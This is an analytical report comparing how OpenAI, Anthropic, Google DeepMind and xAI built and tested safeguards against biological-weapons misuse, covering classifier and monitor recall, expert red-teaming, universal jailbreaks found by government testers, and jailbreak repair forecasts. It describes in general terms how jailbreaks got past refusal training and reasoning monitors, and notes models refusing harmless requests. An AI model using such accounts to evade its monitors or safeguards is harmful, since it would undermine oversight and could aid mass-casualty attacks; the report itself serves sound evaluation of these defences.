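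The same day, an OpenAI representative said of the safeguards, "We basically need, like, near perfection," according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). He added that human monitoring had to catch whatever the automated systems missed, quickly enough to prevent harm.

### How each layer scored

OpenAI tested the layers separately before the release.

| Layer | Test material | Share answered safely, or recall | Precision |
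|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Challenging prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 0.879 | – |
| Refusal training | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 0.969 | – |
| Fast classifier | Text representing ordinary traffic | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult biology conversations | 0.838 | 0.647 |

The refusal scores come from the release candidate and are better than those of o4-mini, which gave safe responses to 77.9% and 90.5% of the same two sets of prompts. The model alone still gave unsafe responses to about one in eight of the red-teamers' prompts and one in 32 of the prompts resembling real traffic. In those cases OpenAI depended on its other layers of safeguards.

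OpenAI set the fast classifier's blocking threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. About a quarter of what the classifier flags is not biology, but this does little harm because the reasoning monitor rechecks it. The monitor's mistakes matter more because a wrong alarm can deny a legitimate user an answer, and about 35% of its alarms on the test set were wrong. OpenAI said it had accepted this to catch more of the dangerous conversations. It did not publish the share of ordinary requests that the system blocks, which Anthropic had used to show that its own classifiers had become usable.

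The monitor's 83.8% recall in July can't be compared with the 98.7% from April because the two tests were too different. In July, OpenAI deliberately included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor, along with borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. Biology experts labelled every example by hand. The July monitor may well be better than the April one despite its lower recall, but it still missed about one in six of the cases it was supposed to stop.

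### What the scores imply together

Someone seeking dangerous help has to get past several layers, which is less likely than getting past any one of them. If the layers' errors were independent, the fast classifier would send 96.0% of dangerous biology content to the monitor, which would catch 83.8% of that. Together they would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, and miss about 20%.

The model itself gave unsafe responses to 12.1% of the red-teamers' prompts. If the monitors missed 20% of those responses, about 2.4% of the prompts would lead to an unsafe response reaching the user. The same calculation for the prompts resembling real traffic gives about 0.6%.

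Neither number is a real failure rate, because each score comes from a different set of material and multiplying them treats the sets as one. The fast classifier's recall, for example, was measured on ordinary biology, while an attacker may disguise a request so that it doesn't look like biology. The monitor was tested on unusually hard cases, so it would probably do better on a blunt request for a weapon.

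The model's and monitor's errors are also unlikely to be independent, because both are language models and wording that misleads one may mislead the other. That would raise the true miss rate. The system also checks several points in each exchange, which would lower the rate by giving it more than one chance to catch the same request. The published scores don't show which effect is larger.

The most serious problem is that attackers choose what to ask. If each independent try had a 2.4% chance of success, a person would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 29 tries. Someone who found a method that worked could keep using it, and the safeguards would fail against that person nearly 100% of the time until OpenAI noticed.

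Account bans are meant to stop this, because failed attempts leave a record. OpenAI tested them by sending two days of red-teaming traffic through its review process. Every red-teamer active in those two days was queued for high-risk review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, though people employed to ask dangerous questions are much easier to spot than someone trying to avoid attention. OpenAI did not say how many attempts a user could typically make before a ban, and without that number one cannot judge how much protection the bans add.

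### Attacks by experts

OpenAI also recruited 16 members of its Red Teaming Network to attack the layers together. All had PhDs relevant to biosafety and had tested OpenAI's earlier models. They used the product's web interface before release, with early versions of the monitors switched on. Each chose a scoring sheet based on the threat model, tried to get as many points as possible, and submitted the conversations that seemed unsafe.

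The testers made 110 such submissions. They also submitted 69 conversations that they thought were safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. Of the 179 submissions, 16 scored above OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI says that it either fixed the problem behind each of these or decided on review that the content was allowed. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, so the number of real failures could be anywhere from 0 to 16. The 16 also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the testers submitted only the conversations they thought worth reporting.

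FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities that allowed some of the safeguard layers to be bypassed, but not all. It judged ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also identified a weakness in the design, which relies heavily on monitoring the model while it reasons and uses tools. An attacker who defeated that monitoring would face little further protection.

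FAR.AI's 40-hour test was short. The winners of Anthropic's public challenge needed an estimated 50 hours on average to break a comparable kind of defence, so FAR.AI could easily have stopped before finding a complete jailbreak. Its result suggests that the system was not easy to break, but OpenAI needed to show more than that.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran the most thorough test. It had received an early version of the safeguards before o3's release and began a longer collaboration in May, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, models with some protections removed, and the monitor's reasoning. It also turned off account bans for them.

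UK AISI started by testing o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. The collaboration was not tied to a single launch, and by September 2025 UK AISI had produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by retraining classifiers, changing its policy enforcement, and closing gaps in the product's configuration that had let material through unchecked. Testing the monitors alone would not have revealed those gaps, which is a good reason to attack the complete product.

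Seven universal attacks is a lot for a system whose main purpose was to prevent them, although the testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers the safeguards to have become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the most intensive period of testing and repair, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. Even so, testers could still find universal attacks. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives helping developers as one of the institute's two purposes, alongside informing governments. That makes the institute a good partner for repairs. The published figures for this work come from OpenAI.

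OpenAI also gave early access to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the CAISI findings it published concern cybersecurity. In July, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker take over a user's session and impersonate that user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration in general terms. The product therefore still had serious faults when it was released, but they are not evidence either way about the biological safeguards.

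### The novice quizzes

The framework's threshold concerns novices, so OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards in place, would help them. It first piloted the test with experienced red-teamers who had no biosafety background. It then had a vendor recruit contractors from scientific and technical fields other than biology. All of them spent at least a day getting used to the agent.

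Each participant took two 60-minute quizzes with 10 to 15 long-answer questions on producing either abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources but no language model for one quiz, and had ChatGPT agent for the other.

| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT agent | Average score with ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
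| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect of 0.6 in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. OpenAI called this a large effect, although by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. It tested whether the benefit from ChatGPT agent was greater than 0.6 and found no evidence that it was (p = 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax).

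The p-values are close enough to 1 to be fair evidence that the true effects were below 0.6, and not just a sign that the study had too few people. Testing the same data in the opposite direction would give p-values of about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. A smaller benefit remains quite possible. On the abrin quiz, people with ChatGPT agent scored 5.8 points higher on average, and the margins of error allow for anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

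OpenAI cited this study as its reason for thinking that users could not assemble dangerous knowledge by asking for it a little at a time. The study can't support that conclusion, because participants had only an hour and the threat model assumes weeks or months of persistent questioning. Anthropic gave its novices up to 16 hours and a working jailbreak, though in much smaller groups. OpenAI's quizzes are better evidence for the more modest claim that a novice who uses the protected product for an hour learns little more than they would from a search engine.

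### Readiness on release day

By 17 July 2025, all four layers were in operation, and the two monitors covered all of ChatGPT agent's traffic. OpenAI therefore met the most basic requirement, having safeguards in place before the release. Its Safety Advisory Group judged these safeguards and the security controls on the model's weights sufficient. Fortune reported that an OpenAI staff member said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive mitigations.

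There is less evidence that the released system worked. The refusal scores came from the release candidate, but the 16 experts attacked early versions of the monitors, and UK AISI found its seven attacks while OpenAI was still changing the system. When OpenAI published the system card, it had not yet given UK AISI the updated version for further testing. Patching an attack shows that OpenAI can fix a fault once someone reports it, but not how long it would take to find the next one.

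That gap matters to OpenAI's argument that the remaining risk was low enough. The company admitted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after the release, but it argued that these would be hard to find, that users who looked for them might be banned, and that it expected to discover and fix any that became public. It gave no measure of how hard they would be to find, such as the hours a skilled attacker would need against the final system. Anthropic had at least published such a figure, though for a different version of its classifiers.

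The trusted access programme was not ready. OpenAI was "building" it in July, a month after saying it was developing the policies. The programme was supposed to give vetted researchers detailed answers to dual-use questions while still blocking weaponization. If anything, its absence made the release safer, since nobody had the less restricted version, but legitimate biologists got the same deliberately vague answers as everyone else. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, according to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers sponsored access to it for trusted developers of biodefence tools.

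Zach Stein-Perlman tracks AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch. Six weeks after the release, he wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) that OpenAI and "especially Anthropic" had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their safeguards against misuse were fairly robust. He thought neither had made a full safety case, a complete argument that the system is safe, but he rated both well above Google DeepMind and xAI on this point. His distinction between decent evidence and a full safety case is fair, because OpenAI reported many tests but did not say what result in any of them would have stopped the release.

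The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, was more enthusiastic. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence of danger, for its detailed system card and for its use of outside testers. Teran left open how well the system would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers, and how quickly it could detect and stop an attacker, among other questions. Those questions cover most of what the safeguards were for, so the praise applies mainly to OpenAI's caution and openness. OpenAI deserved that praise, because it published its monitor's recall on the hardest cases it could assemble when the 98.7% figure from April would have made it look better.

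### GPT-5 and the existing stack

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent, and this time the safeguards were already running. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies the High designation to gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later, more capable updates. The company used the same classifier and monitor models as for ChatGPT agent on all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version. It did not retest these models separately and reprinted their July scores.

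OpenAI retested the refusal training with gpt-5-thinking. On the red-teamers' prompts, the model gave safe responses 92.1% of the time, up from 87.9% for ChatGPT agent. On prompts resembling real traffic, it scored slightly lower than ChatGPT agent, at 95.7% compared with 96.9%.

Outsiders attacked the new model and the existing monitors together much more heavily than they had attacked ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI published more about the effort involved. Nineteen red-teamers with PhDs in biology worked for about 380 hours through the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Only three produced information that OpenAI considered useful in practice for developing a weapon, and it says the monitor would have blocked those. On a platform run by the testing company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted these into six types and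 reviewed ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI attributed the other two to grading mistakes.

FAR.AI returned for 80 hours of testing, twice as long as before. It found one possible way around the whole monitoring system, but the answers it produced were much worse. FAR.AI's summary of its work, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, rates the new safeguards as stronger than those on o3.

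UK AISI got further, finding several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor caught all but one, which evaded every layer. OpenAI said that anyone developing that jailbreak would have triggered numerous flags and eventually a ban. Because GPT-5 used the same monitor models as ChatGPT agent, the flaw in the monitoring may well have been present in July too. OpenAI was still patching it when GPT-5 launched.

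## Safeguards on Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4, for which no threshold was declared crossed

Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also released models in 2025 that did well on tests of dangerous biological knowledge. Neither company declared that a model had crossed a threshold. Google's framework had no rule for models that might have crossed one, and xAI's framework didn't set any thresholds.

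### What an early-warning alert required

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. One level covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a model reaches it if it can make someone with few resources substantially more able to cause mass casualties. Google sets an early-warning alert well below each threshold, so that if a model stays below the alert, the models Google develops before its next round of tests should be unlikely to reach the threshold.

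Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was in force from February to September. When a model set off an alert, Google had to assess how close the model was to the threshold, analyse the risk and make a response plan. Most plans would include safeguards, but if the model was still far from the threshold, the plan could be extra testing. If the available safeguards might not be enough, Google could pause the release, but the framework did not require this.

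Google had a stricter rule for models that had reached the threshold. It could not make them generally available until an internal body had approved a safety case. Version 2.0 does not specify which rule applies when Google cannot tell whether a model has reached the threshold, whereas Anthropic's policy requires the company to assume that it has.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document it usually publishes on a model's tests and limitations. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published it a week later, Fortune (2025) reported. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April and promises a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". According to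 Fortune, an AI governance expert called the card meager and worrisome.

By 9 May, about six weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, Google DeepMind had added the test results to its model card. The model had set off one alert, for help with cyberattacks, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on cyber safeguards. It reported no alert for biological weapons and said it was confident that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach the biological weapons threshold.

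Google found that Gemini 2.5 could lower barriers at several stages of an attack and gave somewhat more help than a web search. It judged the model to be below the threshold because the model did not "consistently or completely" get a user through the hardest steps. The safeguards listed in the model card are general ones, such as filtering the training data, training the model on human feedback and filtering content in the product, and none is specific to biology. Google DeepMind reached the same conclusions about later versions in its June technical report.

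### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

On 1 August, less than seven weeks after that report, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the company could not rule out that it had reached the threshold itself.

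Google had meant the alert to go off well before a model could reach the threshold, but it announced the alert and the possible crossing on the same day, so the public got no advance warning. Anthropic and OpenAI had given 87 and 142 days' notice, respectively. In Google's defence, it followed its framework in testing Deep Think separately, because the model was an exceptional advance on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

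The main evidence came from eight internal and seven external experts who worked through attack scenarios with the model. They estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of an attack, but Google did not publish their estimates. Outside testers found that the model still made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

Google responded with what it called a precautionary approach. It prepared a safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch, and described these safeguards:

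- interventions in the model and the surrounding system to prevent dangerous answers, along with limits on how much each person could use the model;
- monitoring after the fact, in which software flagged possible misuse and people, including weapons experts, reviewed it;
- action against abusive accounts, including disabling them;
- red-teaming of the safeguards, including with universal jailbreaks.

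Google in effect made a precautionary designation, because it treated the model as if it might have crossed the threshold and applied the stricter rule. The safeguards resemble OpenAI's for ChatGPT agent, but Google published almost no evidence of how well they worked. It did not report recall, precision, hours of red-teaming or the number of successful jailbreaks. Stein-Perlman complained that Google had not even specified that it used classifiers to block harmful outputs.

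The card does have scores for general content safety. Deep Think did 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at following instructions while remaining safe, and Google acknowledged that the model sometimes refused harmless requests. Nothing links those refusals to the biology safeguards, so they aren't evidence of how strict those safeguards were.

Google said its protection of the model's weights already met the level its framework recommended, the second on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Google had chosen that level because it thought people with few resources probably couldn't steal the weights.

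### How Google revised its judgment

On 22 September, Google DeepMind replaced the framework with version 3.0. The threshold now depends on whether a model's help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale, and it covers people with moderate resources as well as those with few. Google also extended the safety-case rule from general availability to all external releases of models that reach a threshold. It dropped the sentence about putting a release on hold, but still says it will release such a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

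When Google judges that risk, it may now consider whether another company has an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because releasing its own model would then add little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it lets the least careful company lower the standard for everyone else.

Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the threshold. Google did not publish the analysis. The report also stated that the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the revised alert, even though it scored higher than Deep Think on one set of biology tests and about the same on a virology test. Google based this conclusion on several kinds of evidence, including red-teaming and early results from a laboratory trial with novices. Because both the alert and the model had changed,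 one can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old alert. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

Google updated the framework again in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes a new, higher security level but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

### Grok 4 at launch

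xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Its only framework at the time was a draft from February, in which xAI (2025) said it intended to put adequate safeguards in place before making a model generally available. The draft applied to "future models not currently in development", so it may not have covered Grok 4 at all. It gave the pass marks for its biology tests as "X%", with examples, and promised an updated version within three months.

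xAI published no safety report with the model, as Fortune (2025) noted on 17 July, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, said xAI did nothing to assess safety before release and document the findings. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" that the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Both could be partly right, since xAI may have run tests without publishing them.

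The best evidence about Grok 4's launch safeguards is the LessWrong post *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), by an anonymous outsider who tested the model on 10 and 11 July. The tester added on 15 July that xAI had introduced "rudimentary" keyword filters, apparently for chemical, biological and self-harm queries. These filters stopped none of the methods described in the post. The tester could see only what the product blocked, so xAI may have had weaker filters earlier. Still, there is no public evidence that Grok 4 had any filter for biological weapons in its first days.

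### What xAI documented in August

On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI published its final framework and a model card. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported that Grok 4 without safeguards scored 60% to 71% on the text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, depending on the version. Expert virologists average 22.1% on the test. xAI noted that such scores measure knowledge and don't necessarily mean greater risk. But a company with a rule like Anthropic's would have found it hard to show that Grok 4 was far below the threshold.

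By then, xAI had trained Grok 4 to refuse harmful requests, put its refusal policy in the instructions the model receives with each conversation, and added filters for biological and chemical weapons to all its products. xAI described these filters as models, not keyword lists, so either the tester had misjudged them in July or xAI had since replaced them.

Under the final framework, xAI's models must not give substantial help with five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon: planning, getting around supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding how to alter a pathogen, and laboratory methods. xAI drew up the list with outside specialists, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The filters screen for these topics whatever the model's ability, so xAI, unlike the other companies, does not have to decide whether a model is dangerous before applying safeguards. The disadvantage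 is that no test result obliges xAI to strengthen its safeguards or delay a release.

xAI does set a pass mark. A model may answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on a private biology and chemistry test built with SecureBio. That is a clearer standard than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", but not a demanding one. If each question had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who asked 14 would have about an even chance of at least one answer. xAI also does not say whether the test includes jailbreaks.

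The model card has no score for this test. It instead reports results for thousands of requests about crimes of all kinds. Grok 4 answered almost none of them, and at most 1% when xAI added jailbreaks. These results are weak evidence about biology because xAI did not report results for the biological requests separately or describe people adapting their attacks to the safeguards. Stein-Perlman called xAI's claims dubious and pointed out that the company had not explained what its filters were or how well they worked.

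xAI explained a little more later. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, the company described fixed safety instructions and input filters for developers using the model through its programming interface. In November, in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), it wrote that it trained its input filters on real and artificial data and used Grok to attack them. Both cards describe filters on what users send, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI also check what the model produces. A disguised request that gets past an input filter would then meet only the model's own refusal training.

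*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls xAI's approach to misuse disappointing but much less important than the company's poor plans for other catastrophic risks.

### Were the undesignated models less dangerous?

The day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a critic of its weight-security rules argued that OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely to have crossed the same threshold, but had much weaker safeguards. Models already outscored virologists on some of the best available tests, and no one knew how much those scores meant models could help novices in practice. The critic reasoned that if Anthropic could not rule out danger from Claude Opus 4, other companies had little reason to be more confident about similarly capable models.

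Google's findings partly support this argument, because a model that lowers barriers at several stages of an attack is not clearly far enough below the threshold to satisfy Anthropic's rule. Google later concluded that Deep Think was below the threshold, which suggests that the weaker Gemini 2.5 Pro was too. But that doesn't settle the comparison, because Anthropic never established that Claude Opus 4 was above its threshold. The companies also used different tests and definitions, so the claim that the models were equally likely to be dangerous is plausible but unproven.

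The criticism of the safeguards is better supported for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for o3. Google documented no biology-specific safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it may have had some it did not describe. OpenAI had already given o3 a reasoning monitor, even if its test of the monitor was weak.

### The effect of a designation

| Model | Release in 2025 | Company's position on biological risk | Published tests of biological safeguards |
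|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March | Below the threshold, no alert | None |
| o3 | 16 April | Below High | Monitor's recall on red-teamers' conversations |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | Could not rule out crossing | Bug bounties, automated attacks, a novice trial |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | No threshold to cross | None at launch; general refusal scores in August |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July | Treated as High | Scores for each layer, expert attacks, novice quizzes |
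| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August | Could not rule out crossing | None |

Google's two models are the most useful comparison because the same framework covered both. Google described safeguards specific to these weapons only for Deep Think, the model that might have crossed the threshold. The designation may have prompted this work, but Deep Think was also more capable, and Google might have protected it better anyway.

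OpenAI built a monitor for o3 before its framework required one, but it expected to need one soon, so the prospect of a designation may have mattered more than the designation. xAI added filters without a designation or the prospect of one, but an outsider first noticed them six days after Grok 4's release.

Six models from four companies are too few to separate the effect of a designation from that of the company's attitude to safety. A company that worries about biological weapons is likely both to write a stricter framework and to start building safeguards early. A designation also did not guarantee that outsiders could check the result. Google did the internal work its framework required for Deep Think, including a safety case, but did not release the evidence.

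## Finding and repairing jailbreaks after release

Anthropic and OpenAI both released their models expecting that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI had admitted this about ChatGPT agent. In its report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said its ASL-3 standard does not require safeguards to be 100% effective, since the criteria for repairing jailbreaks and monitoring performance would be pointless if nobody could get past the classifiers.

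Both companies therefore had to rely partly on fixing jailbreaks after release. They thought a novice would need a model's help for weeks or months, so a jailbreak that stopped working after a few days would be of limited use. How useful a jailbreak is depends on how quickly the company learns of it and fixes it.

### How a jailbreak comes to light

Anthropic kept its bug bounty running after the release. It offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a jailbreak, with higher rewards for those that worked on more questions and gave better answers. The company calculated that a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour. The same person could instead sell the jailbreak on the black market, so Anthropic planned to reconsider its rewards if it found that jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere. By February 2026 it was offering up to $45,000, and more than 100 people a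 month had taken part on average, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

Participants get free access to a version of the model where Anthropic can monitor their attempts and train on them. They also sign a non-disclosure agreement, so jailbreaks found this way start out secret. That is safer, but nobody outside the company can count the jailbreaks or measure how long repairs take.

Anthropic also hired threat intelligence firms to search public forums and black markets for working jailbreaks. The firms look for leaked access keys too, especially those of customers whose access bypasses the classifiers.

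Neither method is likely to catch someone who finds a jailbreak alone and uses it quietly, because that person has no reason to claim a reward or post the jailbreak. Offline monitoring, in which slower classifiers check past conversations, could catch them. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic named offline monitoring and the bug bounty as the two ways it might detect a new jailbreak.

By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it had not found the results actionable enough to prioritize. One likely reason is that real attacks are very rare among harmless biology conversations, so even an accurate monitor would produce mostly false alarms. The decision may have been sensible, but it left Anthropic less likely to notice the attackers it should worry about most.

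Some of that ability may return. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic aims to build a largely automated system by January 2027 to investigate patterns of misuse across many users, starting with cyberattacks. For safety reasons, the company is also changing how it retains data for certain future models.

### Retraining a classifier

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can use language models to write many variations of it and retrain the classifier on them. A classifier trained only on the original might learn its particular wording and miss a slightly altered version.

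Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from its first bug bounty into an earlier and a later half, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier ones and tested it on the later ones. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took 1 to 2 hours, though Anthropic said that putting a classifier into the product could sometimes take days longer.

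The test used stored data. The people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old prototype and had never faced the retrained classifier. They were in the same contest and had the same ten questions as the people who wrote the earlier prompts, and some were probably still refining attacks they had started in the first half. A real attacker whose jailbreak stops working will look for another. The result shows that Anthropic could quickly block attacks similar to those it had already seen, but not how long the block would hold.

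Retraining also made the classifier flag more harmless questions. On test sets such as the biology questions in GPQA, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably offset this by adding more harmless advanced biology to the training data. Without a correction like this, a company that repaired several jailbreaks in a row could end up with a classifier that biologists would find too strict to be useful.

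Anthropic expected real repairs to take much longer than the two or three hours it needed in the test. It wrote that it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days. If an attack revealed a fundamental weakness, it might have to develop a new technique or redesign the system, which would take weeks to months. These times start only when Anthropic learns of the jailbreak.

The October 2024 plans included a stopgap for jailbreaks that Anthropic could not patch immediately. Anthropic would change the model's instructions to reinforce their safety constraints, and pass difficult cases to human reviewers. New instructions might not help much against a good universal jailbreak, which is designed to make the model disregard such constraints.

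### The forecast of one day in 5 to 10

Anthropic combined its expectations about attack and repair in a forecast that "highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks" would generally be available on no more than one day in every 5 to 10. It defined "publicly known" jailbreaks as those people could easily find by searching the internet for a term like "jailbreak", and "highly effective" ones as those that left the answers detailed and accurate enough to help an attacker.

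The company did not show a calculation behind these numbers. It argued that such jailbreaks were hard to find, that it would notice and repair them quickly, and that each repair would tend to make the system more robust against other attacks. It also argued that the classifiers cover so few topics that most people have little reason to attack them.

Over twelve weeks, one day in 10 is about 8 days, and one day in 5 is about 17. Whether Anthropic stays within that range depends on how often public jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. If each lasted five days, the forecast would allow for two or three in twelve weeks. A jailbreak that needed a six-week redesign would last 42 days, so Anthropic could have only one every seven months and stay within the range.

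Even 8 days of access is a lot for someone who plans ahead. Anthropic expected a novice to need dozens of queries, which a person can send in an afternoon. The best reason to doubt that this would be enough is that laboratory work goes wrong in unexpected ways, raising new questions throughout a project, though a project that takes months can also absorb some delays. If the days with a working jailbreak fell at random, someone who got stuck would wait an average of four to nine days for the next one. But these days would come in runs, because a jailbreak works until somebody fixes it. Some waits would be longer, and some runs might provide a week or more of uninterrupted help.

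So interruptions alone would not stop a patient attacker, and Anthropic's argument also depends on other assumptions, most importantly that short periods of help are of little use. Anthropic admitted that someone might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out without AI, but it provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, which a single conversation could do much to solve. This is a good objection, particularly for attackers with some scientific training, who would get stuck less often than novices.

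Anthropic also relied on the expectation that jailbreaks would make the model's answers worse. The evidence for this was thin and came mainly from its small novice trial and the public challenge. Cunningham and colleagues later warned that attackers can probably develop new versions of these jailbreaks that degrade the answers less.

The forecast also excludes secret jailbreaks. Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to find one well before the bounty participants and others looking for them did. An attacker who wanted to buy one would need a seller who had kept it from the company, and would risk being caught making the purchase. These points are reasonable, but they depend on the bounty participants being at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the people Anthropic is worried about.

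If public jailbreaks became far more common than expected, Anthropic thought it would very likely notice and could then consider more costly measures. Its examples included more powerful classifiers and classifiers that read the model's internal state, but it did not commit to any of them.

### Availability and repair up to February 2026

Anthropic checked its forecast in the February 2026 risk report, about nine months after the release. The forecast would have allowed for roughly 27 to 55 days with a public universal jailbreak in that time. Anthropic was not aware of any public universal jailbreaks. Its threat intelligence firms had not found any universal jailbreaks in private spaces either, though the company noted that the firms might have failed to get into the right spaces.

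This is good evidence about public jailbreaks, because a company that pays people to look for them is unlikely to miss one that anyone can find with a search engine. The forecast was right and, if anything, too pessimistic, but the reason is less clear. The classifiers may have been very hard to break, or few people may have cared enough to try, as Anthropic had suggested. A lack of interest would protect Anthropic less, since it could end as soon as the classifiers began to annoy more people.

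Repair went less well. The bug bounty and outside testers had found jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, which it was still working on. It wrote that these jailbreaks had taken "longer to remediate than we had hoped", but did not say how long or how many there were. It replaced the estimates of 1 to 10 days and of weeks to months with a list of factors that affect how quickly it responds, such as how good the jailbreak is and how much a fix would inconvenience legitimate users.

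The slow repairs did not count against the forecast, because the jailbreaks were secret. If one had leaked, it would have stayed available for as long as the repair took. The forecast succeeded because no public jailbreaks appeared, so Anthropic had no chance to show that it could remove one quickly. Repairing jailbreaks quickly is one of the criteria in its Deployment Standard. In May 2025 its main evidence of speed was the test on stored data, and its experience with real jailbreaks turned out worse than it had expected.

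Anthropic did not explain the delays, but some of its other practices suggest a cause. Before it deploys a significant change to the classifiers, it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty on the new version, which is a good precaution but probably adds weeks. Some flaws also need more than retraining. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's safeguards. The company patched some of the underlying flaws, but one led it to restructure the safeguards.

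Anthropic also became less confident about secret jailbreaks. In May 2025, it thought an attacker was unlikely to find a highly effective one on their own. By February 2026, it called this "plausible". But it was reassured that extensive red-teaming had found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks and that many of them exploited overlapping weaknesses, so repairing a known jailbreak might also block an unknown one.

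In February, Anthropic quoted its old forecast but did not make a new one, concluding only that public universal jailbreaks were rare. In its roadmap, the company promises protections at least as rigorous as its existing ones but writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. This is more honest, since attackers keep adapting, but it gives outsiders nothing to check.

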